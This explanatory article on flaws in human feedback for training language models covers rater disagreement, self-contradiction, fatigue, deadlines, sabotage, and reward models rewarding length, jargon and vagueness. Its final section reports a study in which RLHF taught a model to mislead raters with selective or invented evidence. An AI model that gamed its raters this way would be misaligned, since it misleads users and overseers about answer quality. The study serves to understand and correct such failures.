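# Biases and quality problems in human feedback used to train language models, and their effect on fairness

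## How human judgments become a training signal

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's answers. A developer first trains a model to predict text from the web and other sources. This base model has wide knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then pays or invites people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answers they favour. The best-known method for using these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2023 it had become the central method for preparing chatbots for release.

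The judgments vary in quality. Raters tire, miss mistakes, lack relevant expertise, and often differ in background from the people who will use the model. Training can carry any of these faults into the model's behaviour, sometimes at the expense of particular groups. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) found little public work that systematically listed such problems, and drew up an early list in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the problems by training stage and separated those that better practice could fix from those that would require a different method. They put carelessness and the unrepresentative selection of raters in the first group, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks and of representing a diverse society with a single scoring function in the second.

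### The rater's task

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked OpenAI documents, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The username is missing, but a summary of the user's "memories" sometimes appears above the prompt, outlining what they have used the chatbot for and in some cases where they may live. The rater summarises what they believe the user is asking for, then rates and criticises a set of replies. According to one instruction guide, an excellent reply should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and have a clear, natural and appropriately warm style.

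Much of this depends on the rater's judgment. The summary is a guess about a stranger's intent, and "appropriately warm" has no fixed scale. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which retells the same reporting, adds that raters look for stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The guidelines also bar the chatbot from claiming to have a human life, such as by saying what it likes to do "as a chef". Raters earn more than $50 an hour. One called the job very rote and complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict.

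The guide asks for accurate help, but according to Tech Times UK, the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, perhaps because other teams do. If the report is right, a Lily rating reflects the manner of a reply more than its accuracy.

The leaked material concerns the rater's side of the process. An older OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), shows what can happen to ratings afterwards. It describes how the researchers turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers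 used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a rater. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. No rater took part in that last step, so the only human guidance came through what the reward model had learned from the rankings, good or bad.

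In the raters' judgment, the method worked well. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In a preliminary check, raters who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had matched the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

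### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models are usually trained on preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A ranking of four answers gives six such comparisons.

Suppose a user asks for a short computer program that returns the average of a list of numbers. Answer A has helpful comments and a friendly explanation, but it crashes if the list is empty. Answer B is a few bare lines and handles the empty list correctly. Of 100 raters, 73 choose A.

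To turn such a split into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two scores to the probability that a rater prefers one answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as follows, with x for the prompt and r for the score, or reward, of an answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

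Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Inverting the formula for the example gives a gap between A and B of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

Nobody calculates these gaps by hand. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

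$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. Some loss is unavoidable when raters split 73 to 27. If the reward model gives A and B the same score, the average loss is 0.69. A gap of 1 in favour of A lowers it to 0.58, but a gap of 3 raises it to 0.86 because the 27 contrary judgments then add much more loss. The loss is lowest at the gap for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A real dataset does not need a hundred judgments of one pair, or even two, because the network also generalises from similar pairs.

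Such scores are meaningful only as differences between answers to the same prompt. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding a fixed amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The size of the difference reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other, and is a poor measure of how much better it is. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of answer. Raters always value the ordinary type at 1. They recognise the other type's value, which is 10, only 40% of the time, and take it to be worth nothing the other 60%. On average they value it at 4, four times as much as the ordinary type, but it still loses most of the comparisons.

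### From the reward model to the finished model

The language model that trains against these scores is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Its target has two parts. It should earn a high average reward, and it should stay close to a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after imitating the raters' written answers. A penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference, and a number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. The policy that strikes the best possible balance has an exact form:

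$$P_{\text{policy}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x) \times e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of an answer y is proportional to (∝) its probability under the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of its reward. A final rescaling makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. A high β keeps the policy close to that point, so the ratings make little difference, while a low β turns small gaps in reward into large gaps in behaviour. Suppose the two programs from before have a reward gap of 1 and the reference policy was equally likely to write either. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A rather than B 73% of the time, the same split as among the raters. This rises to 88% with β at 0.5 and above 99.9%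 with β at 0.1. Developers cannot set β close to zero, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the penalty have often ended up producing nonsense that scored well.

The reference policy matters as much as the reward. If it was ten times likelier to write B than A, then at β = 1 the trained policy still writes B nearly four times out of five, even though the raters preferred A. Bias in a finished model's answers can therefore come from the web text that shaped the reference policy or from the raters who shaped the reward. The reward can also reflect pretraining, since the reward model usually starts from a pretrained network. Casper and colleagues give the example of a base model in which a confident tone is correlated with correct answers. A reward model that starts from it may learn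 to score confidence highly for its own sake, and training then reinforces that tone in the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, rearranged the formula for the policy to express the reward in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to an answer. They then substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. This allows the policy to be trained directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

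### Human ratings and automatic feedback in 2026

Developers can also use verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation ends in the right number. For the two averaging programs, a test with an empty list would fail A and pass B, no matter how many raters liked the comments in A. But these checks miss any errors the tests don't cover, and they cannot measure whether an explanation is clear to a beginner or whether a reply to a worried user is condescending.

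Some feedback comes from a language model, which judges answers by written criteria in place of a human rater. Rafailov and colleagues described this in 2023 as an established way to produce extra comparisons on matters such as safety, with people supplying little more than the criteria. Human judgment still enters through whoever writes those criteria and through any human feedback used to train the judging model.

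People are still part of the process. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic also uses human review, for users who have switched the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies involved have more than 10,000 contractors, and that several lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. Some of what developers buy as human feedback may therefore be AI feedback.

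The number of people hired to rate answers shows that human judgment is still worth paying for, but it is a poor guide to how much that judgment shapes a model's final behaviour. Rankings on 33,000 prompts were enough to train InstructGPT's reward models, which could then score any number of new answers, so a modest number of ratings can influence a large amount of training. Automatic checks can also run as often as a developer's budget allows. Press reports about contractors therefore cannot establish how much human ratings, reward models and automatic checks each contribute. It is safer to infer what kinds of qualities human raters are needed to judge. Those that Lily's raters look for, such as tone, tact and a grasp of what the user meant, are hard to assess with a simple automatic check.

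### Error, bias and disagreement

The reward model's training data contains choices without the reasons for them, and quite different situations can lie behind the same 73%.

Suppose that A is the better program for this user, whose lists are never empty, and that the 27 raters who chose B misread something or clicked the wrong button. If such slips are equally likely whichever answer is better, they are random error, and collecting more ratings can correct for them. When each rater is right 73% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of 25 more than 99%.

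Suppose instead that the user does need to handle empty lists, and that most raters chose A because it looked more thorough and never ran either program. Their mistakes lean the same way, so they form a systematic bias. Another thousand raters would probably repeat the mistake, which would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The cause here is a surface feature, a property such as length, formatting or confident tone that can sway a rating without making the answer better. Casper and colleagues note that raters may also share a mistaken preference for evasive replies with little substance when the instructions ask for answers that satisfy certain constraints.

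The raters may also have made no mistake. Beginners may want the explanation in A while experienced programmers want the bare lines of B, and the pool may simply have contained more beginners. Averaging hides this honest disagreement, and the standard formulas don't represent it separately. Casper and colleagues observe that current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preference prevails and under-represented groups may be disadvantaged. Disagreement is common enough to matter. In the three projects whose figures they collected, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time.

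The reward model learns the same gap of about 1 in all of these cases. Telling them apart requires information from outside the comparison, such as a test of the program, a second judgment from the same rater, or a record of who the raters were.

### Three senses of unfairness

Faults in feedback become a fairness problem when they harm some people more than others. This can happen in at least three ways, and each has to be measured differently.

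A quality-of-service gap exists when one group of users receives worse or less safe answers than another, even if no single answer is offensive. A researcher can look for one by posing as different users, asking a model the same question, and comparing how accurate the replies are or how often the model refuses.

A model can also represent some groups' opinions poorly, giving answers on contested questions that are close to the views of one part of the public and far from those of another. The natural way to measure this is to compare its answers with surveys of each group, though whether a model should reflect public opinion at all is debatable.

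The remaining sense concerns whether a model's output stereotypes a group or implies lower regard for the way its members speak or write. A reward model would have the second problem if it gave the same content a lower score in a regional or ethnic dialect. The usual test changes only the name of the group or the dialect and checks whether the result changes.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. A model could help everyone equally well with their code and still repeat stereotypes in its stories. Ouyang and colleagues found a related split in InstructGPT. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it was not significantly better on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for social bias. GPT-3 had never trained on the raters' judgments, so its bias on those tests must have come from somewhere else, most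 plausibly its pretraining text. The comparison indicates that this round of human feedback did not remove that bias. Determining whether feedback adds bias of its own is harder and requires measuring the raters and the reward model as well as the finished model.

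## Why raters contradict each other and themselves

Developers and researchers often give several raters the same pair of answers to see whether they choose the same one. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Agreement was similar among the experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. *TaP* (2025) reported higher agreement, close to 80%, between human raters on a sample of 300 pairs.

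### Agreement beyond chance

Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who toss a coin over every pair will still agree half the time. The statistic kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If raters choose each side equally often, p_e is 0.50, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.43, calculated with a version for more than two raters. Researchers conventionally call both values "moderate". The experts agreed more on law and regulation (0.50) than on daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35).

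Kappa is harder to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose raters mark 80% of answers as safe. Two raters who applied labels at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time, so the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports raw agreement because of this problem, and all three of its trained raters agreed on 81% of items. Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem because a developer can shuffle which answer appears first.

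Good raters can still agree only moderately often. Suppose one answer in every pair is better and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time. Two raters will both be right on 70.6% of pairs and both wrong on 2.6%, so they will agree on about 73%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its raters' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from their choices. But in the example above, a model that always picked the better answer would match an individual rater 84% of the time, so the agreement rate would be too low a limit. Agreement also doesn't reveal systematic bias, because raters who make the same mistake still agree.

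### What raters disagree about

Much of the disagreement between raters is about whether either answer is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six raters judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers left out one rater who agreed with the others noticeably less than they agreed among themselves. In 63% of the conflicts among the remaining five, one rater called a tie and the other picked an answer. When two raters both picked an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, undecided raters have to choose anyway, and many of their choices will conflict.

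Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, looked for the reasons behind disagreement. They re-examined part of Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and allowed their own raters to answer that both replies were good or both were bad. They then sorted the pairs on which those raters disagreed:

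| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for the same fault or merit | 37% |
| Different criteria | 29% |
| A subjective question with too little context | 28% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 4% |
| A plain mistake | 2% |

Raters can disagree because they value different qualities in an answer. One user in the dataset wants a program that reads e-books aloud. One answer is a question about the user's budget, and the other contains product recommendations. A rater who values precision may prefer the question, while one who values speed may prefer the recommendations. Raters also differ in how good an answer must be for them to accept it. In another exchange, a newcomer to a city asks how to meet people, and neither answer helps much. A strict rater rejects both, while a lenient one finds one of them slightly better.

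The sorting reflects the researchers' own reading of the conversations, and a mistake that every rater makes would not appear as disagreement. Still, judging by the 2%, catching slips would probably remove only a small part of the conflict. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs that their raters agreed were both bad. In three quarters of these, both answers were harmful, or both were wrong or irrelevant. In one pair, both answers helped the user plan a burglary. The original raters had no way to reject both, so the dataset records one of them as the preferred answer.

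### The same person, asked twice

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that raters often contradict their own earlier choices, so disagreement doesn't come only from differences between people. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal details about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

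These raters had asked the questions themselves, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. Yet they agreed with their own earlier choices about as often as the experts and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and a change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. With 75 judgments, the margin of error is at least ten points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

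A self-agreement rate of 68% is compatible with a real preference. A rater who has an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer each time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Repeated judgments would reveal that preference, but developers usually collect only one.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched larger datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. They argue that developers have put great effort into combining ratings and too little into checking whether each rating expresses a preference at all. Most preference datasets can't be used to check this because the same rater seldom judges the same answer twice, but the team found two with suitable repeats or near-repeats.

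For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, which raters did not see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Both datasets contain scores rather than preference comparisons, and the PluriHarms raters judged users' requests without seeing any answers, so findings from these datasets may not fully apply to the comparisons usually used to train reward models.

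Ghafouri and colleagues identified similar prompts using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within raters. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

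The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of them the two prompts differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps about pupils, so a rater could reasonably score them differently. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

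The 19.9% rate for PRISM conflicts with an appendix, which gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. The difference is unexplained, but the larger pool may have matched prompts alone. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, and different answers deserve different scores, so 19.9% is the safer figure. Ghafouri and colleagues also write that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, which fits the larger pool better than the smaller one.

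The equivalent prompts in PluriHarms also show when such swings matter. Two of them ask how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. About 22% of raters scored these more than 30 points apart, but the swings went in both directions and cancelled out, as random error does, leaving averages of 48 and 49. Another two ask how to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls. About 24% of raters scored these more than 30 points apart, including one who gave scores of 100 and 0, and the averages were 80 and 65. If these two requests really are equivalent, as a single researcher judged, the wording shifted scores in one direction, and more ratings would not close the gap.

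### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at the clearest cases in PRISM, the 44 inconsistent pairs in which a rater had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One rater gave the answer "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Sixty years of survey research may help explain why raters contradict each other and themselves. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences while answering, based on whatever stands out at that moment. For instance,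 they choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are the same.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind the score | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands a score | The reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
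| Measurement artifact | A misreading of the answer or the task | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each kind of inconsistency calls for different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values, so Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference does contain some information, even if a rater sees the neutral reply about Kanye West as balanced one day and evasive the next. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of settings, the researchers accept that training on this weak preference can be reasonable. For an artifact, the developer should repair the task.

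Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes among them cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in ratings generally. The researchers also sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the exchange. They had decided that greetings offer no basis for one, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

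Some of the 44 may have a simpler cause. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, raters scored two answers from the same model, shown together. Short replies such as "You're welcome" could easily come out identical, and a rater given a slider for each copy might score them differently, assuming the task called for a difference. That difference would be a result of the interface, not evidence about stability over time. Four of the published examples, including "Hello", also contain a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, where a slider might rest if the rater never moved it.

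Consistency checks also miss raters who interpret a criterion differently but apply it consistently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third, and each could repeat their own scores perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues say that detecting this requires other methods, such as interviews about how raters understand the criteria.

### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

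Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is more than random error, because it moves the average rating. They grouped the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of that rater's scores}}$$

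A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores in general. The correlation between this ratio and a rater's average harm score was −0.65, so raters with higher ratios tended to judge the content less harmful. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike makes the combined judgment more permissive.

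That reading is open to doubt because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with different levels of harm, so a theme can contain both mild and serious requests. A rater who scores five such prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 may be telling them apart well, but would get a higher ratio, and so look less consistent, than a rater who scores all five near 100.

The scale's upper limit also leaves raters who score near the top less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 50 for scores that average 50, but only 30 for scores that average 90. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for part of this, but a strict rater's scores can still cluster near the top on serious themes and spread out elsewhere. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how the ratio is calculated. A better test would compare how harshly raters judge with how often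 they contradict themselves on repeated items.

Li and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to add together two separate comparisons. In a simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called it harmful if most scored it above 50. Compared with the full pool, 17 of the 150 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 of 150, or about 18.6%. If so, keeping only the consistent raters would flip about 11% of labels. Even that figure comes from discarding half the raters, on a set of prompts that the researchers had filled with borderline cases.

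Developers also cannot easily predict who will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological traits in 97 PluriHarms raters, but these explained almost none of the differences between them. In their model, variation between themes was more than four times as large as variation between raters. The sample could have missed small effects, but the result is evidence against blaming inconsistency on a few bad raters or a particular demographic group.

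A fair argument against inattention as the only cause of raters' inconsistency is that it persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably, and that it depends on the wording and type of content. Lapses may still contribute, since someone can pass a check and misread the next item.

They respond to the objection that errors average out over many ratings by arguing that errors linked to wording or content can all lean the same way. The reactor prompts illustrate this better than the disputed ratio does. They also accept that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model, which matters for the remedies discussed later.

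### Fatigue and distress

A rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions may change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call these the rater's state. They propose that long periods of strain could shift what people prefer, and describe a way to test for this. Specifically, they hypothesise that distressed raters come to favour replies that offer instant comfort and unconditional validation over replies that move on to advice.

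If strain affects a fraction f of ratings and changes a comforting reply's chance of winning by δ in those ratings, the reply's overall chance changes by f × δ. For example, if strain affects one rating in five and adds 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting reply. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not remove this three-point shift.

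Shared conditions create a further problem. Raters who work for the same agency on the same distressing material may shift together, so their judgments are less independent than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the effective number of raters with a standard formula from survey statistics:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group with shared conditions, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the ratings within a group are. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the average rating would be about as uncertain as one from 48 independent people. Checking whether raters agree could also miss a shift that they share.

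These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure raters or models, and nobody has directly measured ρ for this kind of work. Their evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

A full audit would need records that companies normally keep private, including who gave each rating and when. With these, a researcher could check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while allowing for changes in topic and instructions. The proposal also includes an external test that compares a model's replies to prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. A planned pilot would apply this test to three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly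 available model. The pilot would test whether the measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that tired or distressed raters caused that style, because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's preference training.

### Shortcuts and sabotage

Some contradictory ratings come from people who are not trying to judge. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects about workers being fired for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another shared what they said was their termination letter and said they used AI because they "just needed a little boost". Reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and work submitted too quickly. According to a leaked document, they are not allowed to use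 AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They were unsure how much difference this made among hundreds of other raters.

The formulas from the previous section give a rough answer for a simple case. Suppose that 80% of careful raters prefer A. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77%. If one in ten is a saboteur who deliberately makes the opposite choice to a careful rater, it falls to 74%. The reward gap shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.21 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, but A still has the higher reward. Saboteurs would have to make up half the pool to erase the preference, unless a pair has only one rater or the saboteurs concentrate on one topic. One anonymous account is not enough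 to estimate how common they are.

Ratings from AI tools are harder to spot in the statistics because they may make the data look better. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If several raters secretly paste their tasks into similar chatbots, agreement could rise while the number of independent human judgments falls. Any bias the chatbots share would then look like agreement among human raters.

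### Deadlines and changing instructions

Conscientious raters can also produce poor ratings if the job leaves them too little time or guidance. The fullest account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The union released it as evidence of precarious working conditions (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The report combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. The respondents also included search raters, writers and content moderators, so the percentages do not describe chatbot raters alone.

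Of these workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired when the timer ran out and the worker received nothing. Under such rules, raters who stop to run a program or check a source risk losing pay, which gives them a reason to judge by appearance instead. The survey did not measure accuracy, so the link between deadlines and errors is inferred from the incentives and from what workers said.

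Training and instructions also caused problems. Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they were not adequately trained for. Half found the standards for keeping their job somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad work.

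The rater on OpenAI's Project Lily who complained of conflicting instructions earned more than three times the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, so better pay does not necessarily solve this problem. Frequent revisions to the instructions can also create disagreement even when raters make no mistakes. Two people following different versions of a guide may correctly give different ratings, and one person may reverse a judgment after the rules change. Unless the dataset records which version applied to each rating, these cases cannot be distinguished from carelessness.

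According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked "critical expertise". In late 2024 it changed the policy and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

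## What raters reward when they cannot check the substance

When raters judge only the parts of an answer they understand, their ratings still affect how training treats the whole answer. Checking a source or working through an argument takes time, but noticing surface features such as length, a confident tone or many citations takes almost no effort. If good answers usually have these features, relying on them is a reasonable shortcut.

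Training can build the raters' shortcut into the model. The reward model is trained on raters' choices but not their reasons, so any feature that is more common in chosen answers helps it predict which answer raters will choose. The policy then gets higher scores by producing more of that feature, even where it no longer comes with better content. Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they choose the more technical of two otherwise equal answers 54% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of 0.16. With β at 0.1, a policy that began by writing both kinds equally often ends up writing the technical one 83% of the time.

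Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, followed this process from start to finish. They trained a small open model to answer two-choice questions about passages several thousand words long and to argue for its choice. They used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Paid raters then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and earned more if they judged correctly.

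After training, raters approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before and 70.2% after. The model had begun to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Wen and colleagues saw a similar rise with a reward model based on judgments people made without a time limit, so rushed ratings in the training data cannot fully explain it. They also found the pattern in computer code.

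### Testing one feature at a time

A long answer may win because it is long or because it contains more information. To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature of an answer at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by padding it. Because any rewrite can also change other things, such as the smoothness of the wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature. They then compared the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original.

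They did this with 100 questions for each of five features. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used mostly research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. They then compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

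| Feature | What the altered answer adds | How often reward models chose it | How often the human majority chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Padding | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | Unneeded technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims with little detail | About 61% | Far less often |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than raters | About 50% |

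On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for structure and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between the amount of each feature and the choices, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favour responses with more of these features, and −0.12 for the raters, who slightly favoured responses with less of them.

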